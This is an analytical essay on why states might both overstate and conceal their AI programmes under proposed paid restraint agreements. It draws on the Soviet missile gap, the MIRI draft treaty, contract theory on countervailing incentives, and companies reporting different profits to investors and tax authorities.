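# Overstating and hiding AI programmes: two opposite misreports in paid restraint agreements

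## Why a state might both overstate and hide its AI programme

Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit their work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In return, they would receive a restraint payment, which could be money, technology, access to computing or another benefit. Inspectors would check that the recipients keep to the limits. Such an agreement gives a state reasons to misreport its programme in two opposite ways. A state appears to sacrifice more by limiting a larger programme, so it may overstate what it has to get a larger payment. But whatever it reports also becomes subject to limits and inspection, so it may leave part of the programme out.

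Between 1957 and 1961 the Soviet Union claimed a missile force it did not have. How that claim survived and then collapsed is directly relevant to the misreporting of AI programmes.

### Soviet missile claims, 1957 to 1961

On 21 August 1957 a Soviet R-7 rocket became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. Five days later the state news agency announced that the Soviet Union could send a missile to any part of the world, and in October the same type of rocket put Sputnik 1 into orbit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, built on these successes with claims about production. In early 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that serial production of intercontinental missiles was under way. That November he told a meeting of journalists that a factory he had visited produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but did not give their range. In 1960 he compared Soviet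 missile production to a sausage machine. Foreign observers could confirm that the rocket flew but had to guess how many the Soviet Union had.

Moscow made sure they kept guessing. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each side would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the proposal as a scheme for espionage, and in the arms talks of the following years Soviet negotiators resisted foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Many in Washington instead took the refusal to mean that Moscow had something to hide, which is the usual reason a government refuses inspection.

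US estimates of the Soviet missile force rose meanwhile. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they judged that it could field 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two after that. John F. Kennedy made the resulting "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. American U-2 spy planes had been crossing the Soviet Union since 1956, often following the railway lines that a missile base would need, and had photographed the test range but no large deployed force. The flights did little to settle the question, because they had covered only part of the country and anyone who believed in the missiles could assume they were somewhere in the rest.

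The US recovered the first film capsule from CORONA, its secret reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960. Further flights in 1961 photographed much of the territory where analysts expected to find launch sites, and the photographs showed very few. In June 1961 most of the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut the figure to between 10 and 25, and in October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a public speech. Even the September estimate was too high, since the R-7A, the operational version of the rocket, had four launch pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two at the Baikonur test range.

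Washington had built the satellites to find missiles that Moscow was hiding. They also exposed Khrushchev's boast, because a search that covers enough ground limits how many missiles could be there, and he had claimed far more. Until then, closed Soviet territory had hidden the lack of a large missile force as effectively as it would have hidden a real one.

The parallel is limited because Khrushchev wanted to frighten a rival, whereas a state that overstates its AI programme to be bought out hopes for a better offer. Khrushchev's boast harmed the Soviet Union because the rival responded by building more missiles. A state seeking a buyout has less to fear from being believed.

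### The proposed bargain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines what leading AI states could give to others. It sorts these benefits into shared resources for building AI (computing power, data, trained people, knowledge of methods), access to finished systems, and a share of the money AI earns. The givers would be the countries that host frontier developers, mainly the United States and China as of January 2025.

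Many of the reasons Dennis and colleagues record for sharing AI benefits have nothing to do with restraint. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries, and others want those countries to depend less on foreign technology. Sharing becomes payment once the giver attaches a condition, and Dennis and colleagues also describe how a leading state could make access to benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary also called *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, add that promising a share of the benefits might calm a race by making losing seem less bad.

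The form of the payment affects what inspectors later have to count. A state rewarded with chips ends up with more of what the agreement limits, and Clare and colleagues warn that sharing development resources could spread powerful technology with military uses. Access to a finished system that runs on the giver's machines avoids most of that problem. Money gives the recipient the most freedom, including to buy chips.

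*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the restraint itself. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run, the process that produces a model, of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the state has reported and that inspectors can visit. The treaty would also restrict research that would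 make frontier models more capable.

Scher and colleagues suggest that in return, members could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In a later post about countries that might not join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members would get time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications. Poorer members would get technical assistance and help with their costs, and former AI developers would get funded placements in safer research. Countries that refused to join would lose access to advanced chips and could face trade restrictions and sanctions.

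How much a state could gain by overstating its programme depends on how the size of the benefit is set, and neither group gives a formula for this. If every member received the same package, a state would gain nothing by claiming a bigger programme. But a flat package may not attract the states that matter most. The Technical Governance Team calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and proposes that the leading members offer them inducements. A government that took this seriously would see an advantage in being thought to have many chips, or to be about to get them.

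### What governments have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, the paid bargain appears to exist only in proposals. The United States and China, whose participation the MIRI draft treats as essential, have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no payment for restraint, no limit on training and no right of inspection.

China and the US held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, China's commerce ministry announced, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit that followed, they set up a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ even on the subject's name, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls AI. Before the next summit,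 in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After returning from Shenzhen, President Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent also reported an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government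 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing Washington could offer, but days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to them, including to those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Any analysis of misreporting under a paid AI agreement is therefore a forecast, based on the proposals and on bargains over other things.

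### What a state can misreport

An agreement of this kind would begin with a declaration, a state's formal statement of what it has or plans. The state could claim capacity that does not exist (phantom capacity) or leave out capacity that does (hidden capacity). The gain from each kind of lie, and the audience for it, vary across the parts of an AI programme.

Plans are cheaper to overstate than any other part of an AI programme. A government can announce a national AI project, reserve land and sign a provisional electricity contract for a small fraction of what building anything would cost. It would do this to persuade whoever pays for restraint, because giving up an ambitious plan looks like a sacrifice. The same government would hide a plan from inspectors if the plan broke the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a state must report any training run of more than 10^22 operations before it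 starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. To hide a forbidden run, a state would have to leave it out of these reports or describe it as something smaller.

A state can overstate or hide its AI workforce by relabelling people's jobs. If a coalition funds new posts for people who stop working on frontier AI, a ministry gains, at the fund's expense, by listing ordinary software engineers as frontier developers. The ministry has the opposite incentive when it deals with inspectors who enforce a research ban, and would rather list its frontier developers as something else. The draft leaves room for this because it permits narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and the job titles in the two fields overlap. Scher and colleagues find some reassurance in the small number of people involved. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills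 to contribute to the restricted research, few enough for intelligence work and interviews to cover.

The familiar worry about chips is that states will hide them. A chip outside the declaration can train models that the agreement forbids, and Scher and colleagues expect each great power to assume that the other is keeping some back. A state would hide chips from inspectors and rival governments, but it would overstate them to a payer who offered compensation for each one it retired or placed under supervision. A rule written against hiding could make this overstatement easier. Under one clause in the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction, which prevents a state from reporting chips as scrapped and then using them. If payment followed the same count, the state would be paid as much for broken chips as for working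 ones.

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the big ones are. States therefore tend to lie about what is inside. A state can seek a larger payment by showing a finished building with a heavy power connection but few chips, or try to escape limits by describing an AI facility as an ordinary one for business computing. Mixing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware makes inspection harder, and under the draft members should avoid keeping the two together.

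Algorithms are the part of an AI programme that inspectors can observe least. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of secret progress, a run of 10^24 operations could match one that had earlier needed about nine times as many. The state would hide such progress from inspectors, who would otherwise lower the limits, and from rivals, who would copy it. It could also claim a breakthrough it had not made, to raise its payment for restraint or to worry a competitor. If asked for proof, it could answer that no sensible government reveals its best methods. Because an honest state could reasonably give the same answer, a dishonest one could use it to protect a false claim, much as Khrushchev used secrecy.

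These audiences may overlap. In the MIRI scheme, the United States and China would lead the coalition that offers the inducements, and their inspectors would have to approve the larger training runs. A smaller state could not safely give one figure to the officials offering inducements and another to the inspectors, because both might work for the same government. It would have to fit the overstatement and the concealment into a single declaration.

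### Present assets and future plans

A state can both overstate and hide its AI programme because payments and limits often refer to different dates. A payment for restraint compensates a state for what it would otherwise have done, and the evidence for that is a plan, a budget or a growth rate. Limits and inspections apply mostly to things that already exist. Under the MIRI draft, each member has 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and must then update it at least every 90 days. The draft also covers the near future, through reports on training runs and two weeks' notice of any chip transfer, but it has no register of what a state would have built over the next five years without the agreement.

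Suppose a state owns 30,000 chips. It declares 20,000 and presents a programme to reach 120,000 within three years, which it has neither the money nor the intention to carry out. The declaration hides 10,000 chips and includes a phantom expansion of 100,000. These two misreports are consistent with each other, since many countries have few chips and large ambitions, and a state can even cite its low base as the reason it needs to grow so fast. The payer may find the plan implausible, but the declared figures alone do not disprove it. If the payment depended on the present stock instead, the state would have to choose a single number, a choice covered by the payment model in the next section.

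An inspector who visits this state with the register will find all 20,000 chips where they should be. This visit is an existence check, which tests whether the declared items are real and so catches overstatement. Nuclear inspectors call this checking the correctness of a declaration. A completeness check looks for items missing from the declaration, so it catches concealment.

A library performs both checks when it takes stock. To check existence, a librarian goes through the catalogue and looks for each book on the shelves, which reveals entries for books the library does not have. To check completeness, a colleague goes along the shelves and looks up each book in the catalogue, which reveals books that nobody entered. The existence check can miss every uncatalogued book, and the completeness check can miss any number of false entries unless the colleague covers every shelf and then compares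 her total with the catalogue's.

An existence check ends when the inspector has gone through the whole list, but a completeness check has no list to follow, so inspectors can always suspect the state of hiding another site. The MIRI draft proposes narrowing the search with intelligence gathering, chip supply chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of undeclared sites). In the example, a good completeness check might find the missing 10,000 chips.

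Neither check can expose the phantom expansion. The declaration does not say those 100,000 chips already exist, so failing to find them does not prove it false, and inspectors searching for undeclared chips have no reason to look for them. A doubtful payer would have to examine the budget, supplier orders and electricity contracts, and judge whether the state could have paid for the rest. Khrushchev was exposed because he said missiles were already coming off the production line, and analysts could compare that claim with photographs. If he had said only that he intended to build 500 by 1965, satellite photographs from 1961 could not have shown that he was lying.

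## When payment and limits depend on the same declaration

When a state is paid for the chips it already owns, the payment and the limits both depend on the number it declares, so it has to choose whether to overstate or understate that number. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, starting with companies whose output and revenue a government controls.

### A regulated firm with two reasons to lie

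Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, gave this situation its name. A party has countervailing incentives when it has one reason to overstate a quantity and another to understate it. In their model, a firm knows its own costs and a regulator does not. The firm has a reason to overstate its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, because the regulator will then pay more for each unit. But the firm also has a fixed cost, which stays the same however much it produces, and in the model a high marginal cost goes with a low fixed cost. (A power station that is expensive to build may be cheap to run.) A firm that claims a high marginal cost is therefore also claiming a low fixed cost, for which it will get less compensation, and this gives it a reason to understate its marginal cost.

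Whether a party is more tempted to overstate or understate depends on the true value of what it declares. Aguirre and Beitia (2014) explain in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models* that, in this model, firms with low marginal costs mainly want to overstate them, and firms with high marginal costs mainly want to understate them. The two motives balance for a firm somewhere in the middle, and that firm makes no profit. The regulator's best policy is to offer the same terms to every firm near that point.

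Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, explain why the regulator sets one output for a whole group of firms around the middle. The terms meant for the middle firm tempt firms with both lower and higher costs. To discourage the lower-cost firms from claiming those terms, the regulator would order less output from firms just below the middle, and to discourage the higher-cost firms it would order more from those just above. But firms will report their costs truthfully only if higher-cost firms produce no more than lower-cost ones. The two adjustments would violate that condition, so the regulator orders the same output from the whole group. Citing later work by Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, Laffont and Martimort add that the uniform terms arise because Lewis and Sappington assume that fixed cost falls at an increasing rate as marginal cost rises. If it falls at a decreasing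 rate, the regulator can give each firm its own terms, even though the countervailing incentives remain.

A simpler version in the same textbook is closer to a payment for restraint. In it, an efficient firm could earn a lot elsewhere, so the buyer must offer a large payment to attract it, which gives an inefficient firm a reason to pose as efficient. The buyer responds by demanding more output in return for the large payment, because extra output costs the inefficient firm more. Similarly, a coalition that offered enough to sign up a state with a large AI programme would also attract states that only claim to have one, unless it asked for something they could not supply, such as a large number of working chips.

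Laffont and Martimort also discuss a buyout in which a government pays surplus workers to leave a public firm. In the case they illustrate, a government that knew each worker's ability would remove all of the inefficient workers and some of the efficient ones. When the government cannot tell them apart, inefficient workers can claim the terms meant for efficient ones. The government limits this expense by keeping more of the efficient workers, so it buys fewer departures than it would like.

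### When every state reports the same number

In these models the truth matters whatever the firm reports, because the firm still has to produce at its real cost. Without some such link the report is empty. Suppose that the payment to a state, P, depends only on the number of chips it reports, r, and that the burden of limits and inspections, B, also depends only on r. A state that owns n chips then gains

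P(r) − B(r).

The true number n does not appear in this expression, so a state with 10,000 chips and a state with 90,000 will rank all possible reports in the same order and choose the same top-ranked one.

For example, suppose the payment is $3,000 a year per reported chip, and the burden of reporting one more chip rises by $75 for every thousand already reported. The extra payment exceeds the extra burden only up to 40,000 chips, so every state reports 40,000. A state with 10,000 chips invents 30,000, a state with 90,000 leaves out 50,000, and a state with exactly 40,000 tells the truth by coincidence. The motives to overstate and understate cancel at 40,000, but the payer learns nothing from the report about how many chips a state has.

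A report can carry information only if the truth changes what the report is worth to the state. In an AI agreement there are two ways this could happen. A state can use a hidden chip only if the chip exists, and an inspector can expose a phantom chip only because it does not. (Companies that show one set of accounts to both investors and the tax office give some evidence on how well a shared figure works in practice, which the next section takes up.)

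### An example with 60,000 chips

The figures in this example are invented. A state owns 60,000 chips. A coalition pays it $3,000 a year for each chip it declares, up to a maximum of 100,000 chips. A declared chip comes under the agreement's limits, and an undeclared one can do forbidden work, which is worth $5,000 a year to the state. If the state declares d real chips and p phantom chips, and the expected penalty for each hidden chip is f dollars a year, its yearly gain is

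3,000 × (d + p, up to 100,000) + (5,000 − f) × (60,000 − d).

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

In the first case, no one checks that declared chips exist, so declaring phantom chips costs nothing. Whatever else it does, the state will declare the full 100,000 chips and collect $300 million a year. Declaring a real chip then earns nothing extra, because it only replaces a phantom one, and it costs the state the $5,000 it would gain from forbidden use. With no penalty, the state hides all 60,000 real chips, declares 100,000 phantom ones, and gains $600 million a year, half from the payment and half from the hidden chips. The two misreports support each other, because the phantom chips earn the full payment and leave the real ones free for forbidden use. The state would declare its real chips only if the expected penalty reached $5,000 per hidden chip.

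With a perfect existence check, inspectors strike out every phantom chip, so the state can earn the $3,000 only by declaring a chip that exists. Hiding that chip still brings $5,000 but forfeits the $3,000, which leaves a net gain of $2,000. An expected penalty of $2,000 is enough to remove that gain.

The existence check makes the search for hidden chips easier, even though it doesn't detect them itself. Suppose the fine is $50,000 per hidden chip. Without an existence check, inspectors need a 10 per cent chance of finding each hidden chip every year to bring the expected penalty to $5,000. With one, they need only a 4 per cent chance, because an expected penalty of $2,000 is enough.

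Inspections that catch only some phantom chips still reduce the penalty needed to deter hiding real ones. If inspectors strike out half of the phantoms and impose no other punishment, each phantom earns the state $1,500 on average. Declaring a real chip instead earns $1,500 more, so the penalty needed to deter hiding it falls to $3,500. In general, each dollar that inventing a chip costs the state reduces the required penalty by a dollar, until inventing chips is no longer profitable.

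| Existence check | Expected penalty needed per hidden chip | What the state then declares | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 60,000 real, 40,000 phantom | $300 million |
| Catches half of the phantoms | $3,500 | 60,000 real, 40,000 phantom | $240 million |
| Perfect | $2,000 | 60,000 real | $180 million |

A search for hidden chips does not work as well against invented ones. If the search is good enough to raise the expected penalty to $5,000, the state declares all of its 60,000 real chips, but it has no reason to remove the 40,000 invented ones from the list. The coalition goes on paying $120 million a year for chips that do not exist. Inspectors would notice only if their search covered enough of the country to estimate the total number of chips, as CORONA did for missiles.

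With a perfect check that declared chips exist, the coalition could also do without penalties by raising the price. If it paid slightly more than $5,000 for each real chip, the state would declare all 60,000, and the coalition would pay about $300 million a year. Without the check, the same sum would buy only phantom chips, and raising the price would only increase the payment for each one.

All of this depends on whether the state can invent enough chips to reach the maximum. Suppose it can produce convincing paperwork for only 20,000 phantoms. If it also declares every chip it owns, the total is 80,000, and each real chip still adds $3,000 to the payment. A penalty of $2,000 is then enough to stop concealment, even though the phantoms remain. Phantoms harm the search for hidden chips when they take places on the list that real chips would otherwise fill, either because there is a formal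 maximum or because the payer would not believe a larger total.

### Buying chips in order to be paid

A state that can neither declare chips it does not have nor safely hide those it has can instead buy more. Suppose it has no use of its own for more than 60,000 chips. Each further chip it buys and declares still brings in $3,000 a year. If the payments last five years and the chip has no resale value at the end, the state breaks even at a price of $15,000, before the cost of housing the chip. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the five payments are worth about $11,400 today, which lowers the break-even price to the same amount.

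The best new chips cost more than the $15,000 that each would earn over five years. The price that Scher and colleagues gave for sixteen H100s works out at about $31,000 each. But an agreement that pays the same amount for every chip gives the state a reason to look for the cheapest ones that count, including old models and perhaps broken ones. If it found 40,000 at $10,000 each, it would spend $400 million to reach the maximum, receive $600 million over five years, and keep $200 million. Checking that the chips exist would not prevent this, because they are real. The check even encourages the purchase, because without it the state could declare chips it didn't have and would not need to buy any. Raising the payment to discourage concealment also strengthens the incentive to buy. At $5,000 a year per chip, the state would profit, before discounting, on any chip that cost less than $25,000.

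Chips that a state buys in order to be paid for them may endanger the coalition more than chips it only claims to have. Paying for nonexistent chips wastes money, but a state that bought 40,000 real ones would still own them if it left the agreement. A later section describes factories that were paid to destroy a waste gas, which provide evidence that producers respond to payments in this way.

The coalition could refuse to pay for chips acquired after a certain date. It would then need to know how many chips the state owned on that date, and the state would have the same reasons as before to misreport the number. The coalition could also pay by computing power instead of by chip, so that a state would not earn as much for a weak chip as for a strong one. The state could still profit by buying more chips whenever a unit of computing power cost less than the payments it would bring.

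### Discounting inflated declarations

A natural objection is that, if everyone knows states exaggerate, the coalition can mark down every declaration and pay for what it thinks is really there.

Paying for only part of each declared list can save money, but it does not reveal how many chips a state has. In the example without an existence check, suppose the coalition pays for 60 per cent of the chips on each list. A state with 60,000 chips that declares 100,000 is paid for 60,000, which matches its true count, but a state with 20,000 chips that also declares 100,000 is paid the same amount. No discount can distinguish between states that submit the same list. Meanwhile, a state that honestly declares 60,000 chips is paid for 36,000, or $108 million a year instead of $180 million. It will either exaggerate or, if restraint costs it more than $108 million, refuse to join.

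Discounting works better when each additional phantom chip is steadily harder to invent. Ignoring concealment, suppose the first phantom costs almost nothing to fake and each further one costs ten cents more than the last. A state will invent chips until the next one would cost $3,000, which happens at 30,000. The state with 60,000 real chips declares 90,000, and the state with 20,000 declares 50,000. A payer that knows how much faking costs can subtract 30,000 from each declaration to get the true count. Each state still spends $45 million on fakes that don't fool the payer, because the payer would also subtract 30,000 from an honest declaration.

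That result requires the payer to know the cost of faking, and the cost must be the same for every state. Otherwise the payer cannot tell a skilled liar from a large programme. The maximum is again a problem, because a state with 80,000 real chips would stop at 100,000 and the payer would take it for a state with 70,000. Inspectors can help even if they do not catch every phantom, because each extra document or serial number they ask for makes a large lie more expensive than a small one.

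A payer also cannot safely dismiss every doubtful claim. American officials had reasons to doubt Khrushchev's missile claims, but wrongly dismissing them could have been disastrous. A coalition would face some of the same pressure, since the absence of the state claiming the largest programme would do the most harm to the agreement if the claim were true.

### When a state can lie in only one direction

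A perfect existence check rules out overstatement, and a perfect completeness check rules out understatement. In *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) worked out in general what a payer gains from ruling out one of the two. In their model, a payer buys a good from a supplier who alone knows the cost of making it. They compare a supplier who can report any cost with one who can exaggerate it but not understate it. Where incentives are countervailing, in the sense of Lewis and Sappington, the payer always does strictly better with the supplier who cannot understate the cost.

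The gain comes out of the extra profit that a payer must leave suppliers to keep them honest. When suppliers can lie both ways, the payer cannot set this profit freely, because a type of supplier that is paid too little will imitate a neighbouring type, and neighbours will imitate a type that is paid too much. Once the payer has chosen the quantities, these pressures determine how profit must change from each type to the next. As a result, the payer overpays every type except one, somewhere in the middle, which receives only what it could earn elsewhere.

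Suppose suppliers can no longer understate their costs. The payer can then cut what it pays every supplier with costs above that middle type until each receives exactly what it could earn elsewhere. These suppliers can't respond by claiming lower costs, and claiming higher costs would leave them worse off. The payer therefore saves money without changing the quantities it orders. It can save more by ordering less from these suppliers, because it no longer needs the inefficiently large orders it had used to hold down their profits.

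Krähmer and Strausz note that in the opposite case, where suppliers can understate their costs but not exaggerate them, the payer instead stops overpaying the cheaper suppliers. A coalition with no checks would therefore gain something from a perfect check against either exaggeration or understatement, which agrees with the 60,000-chip example. Their theorem leaves out the price of the check, so a coalition would have to weigh the gain against the cost of inspectors.

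The gain also depends on suppliers being tempted to lie in both directions. When every supplier could earn the same amount elsewhere, suppliers want only to exaggerate. Preventing understatement then leaves the best contract unchanged in the standard cases, and Krähmer and Strausz conclude that a payer would not spend money on it. Preventing exaggeration instead would let the payer get the ideal quantities and leave no supplier with extra profit. Similarly, Yoon (2026), in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, finds that preventing bidders from overbidding does not increase the most a seller can earn if they can still underbid. Bidders normally gain by bidding low, so they have little reason to overbid even when they can.

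### What the result takes for granted

Three of the theorem's assumptions would be hard to meet in an AI agreement. One is that the supplier's secret is a single quantity. An AI programme has several parts, and checking that declared chips exist stops a state from exaggerating how many it has but not from exaggerating its plans.

When parties have several secret quantities, the payer's best offer also tends to leave some of them out. Laffont and Martimort credit the explanation to Mark Armstrong. Suppose there are two such quantities and the payer trims every payment slightly. It loses only the few parties who barely found the deal worthwhile on both counts, and it saves the full amount of the trim on everyone else. Some trimming is therefore always worthwhile, and some parties always stay out. A company buying supplies may accept that, but a coalition that needs every state with many advanced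 chips to join would have to pay more than the best offer.

The theorem also assumes that the payer can bind itself to a contract that states what it will do after each possible report. States have no court that could hold them to such a contract. A truthful declaration shows the coalition how little a state might accept, and the coalition could use this to cut the payment the following year. A state that expects such a cut has a reason to misreport from the start, even if the contract as written rewards the truth.

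Penalties have the same weakness. The only penalty a coalition can always impose is to stop paying. Under a perfect existence check, a state that hides all its chips and declares none has no payment to lose. To deter it, the coalition would need another threat, such as the trade restrictions and sanctions that the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes for countries outside the agreement.

Finally, the forbidden lie must be impossible. Krähmer and Strausz's payer can change payments freely because certain suppliers cannot react, and that stops being true once a lie is merely difficult. This does limited damage in the chip example. If inspectors miss one phantom in ten and refuse to pay for the rest without fining the state, each phantom still earns $300 on average, so the state fills its list as before. The coalition then pays for about 4,000 phantom chips and needs an expected penalty of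 $2,300, instead of $2,000, to stop concealment. A fine of $350 for each phantom caught would make inventing chips unprofitable and restore the result of a perfect check. The problem is much worse when inspectors catch few lies, because the fines must then be large and a sovereign state may not pay them.

### Sharing discoveries without verification

A payer could avoid many of these problems by offering a benefit whose size does not depend on a declaration. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a bargain. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that states that have renounced nuclear weapons are not building them.

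In the model, two states pursue AI, and one of them is ahead. In each period, both states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both sides. At some unknown point, a further discovery will produce a transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that reaches it first and a lasting loss to the other. Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. The leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

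No court enforces this bargain. The leader keeps sharing because the other state remains close enough to start racing again. Cash can fail because a leader that pays money and shares nothing extends its lead, which weakens the threat of a renewed race until the leader could stop paying without consequence. The other state can foresee this and will start racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may never begin. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can work where cash fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. For some other values in the model, only cash works.

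They then remove verification from one side at a time. In one version, the state that is behind can do research in secret, but openly using its findings would expose it, as would an accident. For some parameter values, secret research is worthwhile, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, the bargain survives even though the leader cannot check. This happens, for instance, when transformative AI is probably many periods away or when accidents are frequent or damaging, because the slim chance of winning is then worth less than the cost and risk of the research. The state that is behind gets the leader's older discoveries for free in any case.

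In another version, the leader can conceal its own discoveries. The two sides agree that it will hand over one discovery at fixed intervals rather than after each success. Such a deal can also hold for some parameter values, but bad luck can end it. If the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, it has nothing left to share, and the other state cannot tell this apart from cheating. Stafford and Trager did not model a bargain in which neither side can check the other.

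The results show that a paid agreement can sometimes tolerate concealment. They are much less informative about false claims of progress, because the model assumes that both states know at the start how far apart they are. Whether a deal is possible can depend on that distance. With one set of values, the bargain works only if the second state is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, it would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep everything to itself. A state three discoveries behind would therefore gain by convincing the leader that it was only two behind. The version of the model with secret research does not cover this case, because it lets the weaker state hide discoveries but not claim ones it has not made.

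## Companies that report high profits to investors and low profits to the tax office

A company, like a state in a paid restraint agreement, can gain by overstating its position to one audience and understating it to another. Its managers want to report high profits to investors, to raise the share price and often their own pay, but low profits to the tax office, to reduce its tax. Researchers can measure both kinds of misreporting unusually well because companies file accounts every year and regulators make some of them publish corrections.

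### Why companies have two profit figures

Desai (2005), in *The Degradation of Reported Corporate Profits*, asked how American companies could overstate their profits to investors while understating them to the tax authorities. He answered that, in practice, they keep two sets of financial statements, one reporting book profit to investors and the other reporting taxable profit to the government.

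The two sets follow different rules for good reasons. In a 1979 case about the inventory of a toolmaker, Thor Power Tool, the US Supreme Court held that financial accounts exist to give useful information to managers, shareholders and others with a legitimate interest, whereas tax law exists to raise revenue fairly (Oyama 2026, *米国法人代替ミニマム課税の展開*, a Japanese history of US minimum taxes). Suppose a company earns $1.5 million before counting the cost of a new $1 million machine that will last ten years. In its accounts for investors, the company spreads the cost over those ten years and reports a profit of $1.4 million. Tax law may let it deduct the whole cost at once, to encourage investment, so its tax return shows $0.5 million. Both figures are legitimate, but because investors and tax officials expect them to differ, a manager can use the gap to hide a false figure.

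In the late 1990s, US companies' book profits increasingly exceeded their taxable profits. Hanlon and Shevlin (2005), in *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income*, note that many people suspected managers of inflating book profits or sheltering taxable profits, but that nobody knew the cause for certain. Taxable profit can also change greatly for legal reasons. According to official figures that Oyama reproduces, large US corporations reported $1,324 billion of book profit for 2017 and only $662 billion of taxable profit. For 2018 the figures were $2,266 billion and $2,220 billion. Companies appear to have shifted taxable profit into 2018 because the tax rate fell that year. A one-off tax on past foreign earnings also raised taxable profit for 2018.

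### Paying tax on profits that did not exist

A company that invents profits can leave them off its tax return, but this widens the gap between the profits it reports to investors and those it reports to the tax office. *How Much Will Firms Pay for Earnings That Do Not Exist?*, a 2004 study by Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew, measured how much tax companies paid on invented profits. It covers companies that corrected their accounts after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, accused them of fraud between 1996 and 2002. Chicago Booth's *How Much Are Nonexistent Earnings Worth?* summarises the study. The sample includes 27 of 140 accused companies. Many of the others never corrected their accounts, because they went bankrupt or another company bought them.

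For each company, Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew subtracted the tax in the corrected accounts from the tax in the original ones. Material Sciences, for example, overstated its 1996 profit by $5.6 million. It originally reported $6 million in tax and later corrected this to $3.8 million, so it had paid about $2.2 million in tax on profits it never made. The 27 companies together paid $320 million in tax on $3.36 billion of invented profit. They report an average of 11 cents of tax per invented dollar, though dividing the total tax by the total invented profit gives about 9.5 cents.

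The top federal tax rate was then 35 per cent, so the companies avoided most of the tax they could have owed on the invented profits. A company could claim that the tax would fall due later, attribute the profit to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, or offset it against past losses. But a company that reported profit without paying tax had to explain the difference in its accounts and on a schedule to its tax return, and an analyst might ask about it. Paying the tax removed the need to explain, and Chicago Booth points out that the tax office has no reason to investigate an overpayment. One of the companies shipped empty boxes to a fictitious customer at an employee's address and then sent invoices. Paying tax on such a sale would have made it look more genuine.

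These results show that some managers will have their company pay substantial tax to overstate its profits. They do not show how many managers the tax deterred, because companies that decided against fraud would not be among the accused. The tax was also a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the company paid it, while the managers stood to gain from bonuses and from selling shares before the truth came out. In most of the cases, the SEC accused the chief executive of taking part. New managers could later ask for the tax back, since the company had never owed it.

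### The case for a single figure

Desai proposed bringing the two profit figures together. If a company had to use the same figure for both purposes, inflating it would raise the tax bill and understating it would disappoint investors. In the payment model, these are called countervailing incentives. Shareholders and the tax office would also benefit from each other's scrutiny. The 27 companies are evidence against part of this argument, because their managers inflated profits even when it raised the tax bill.

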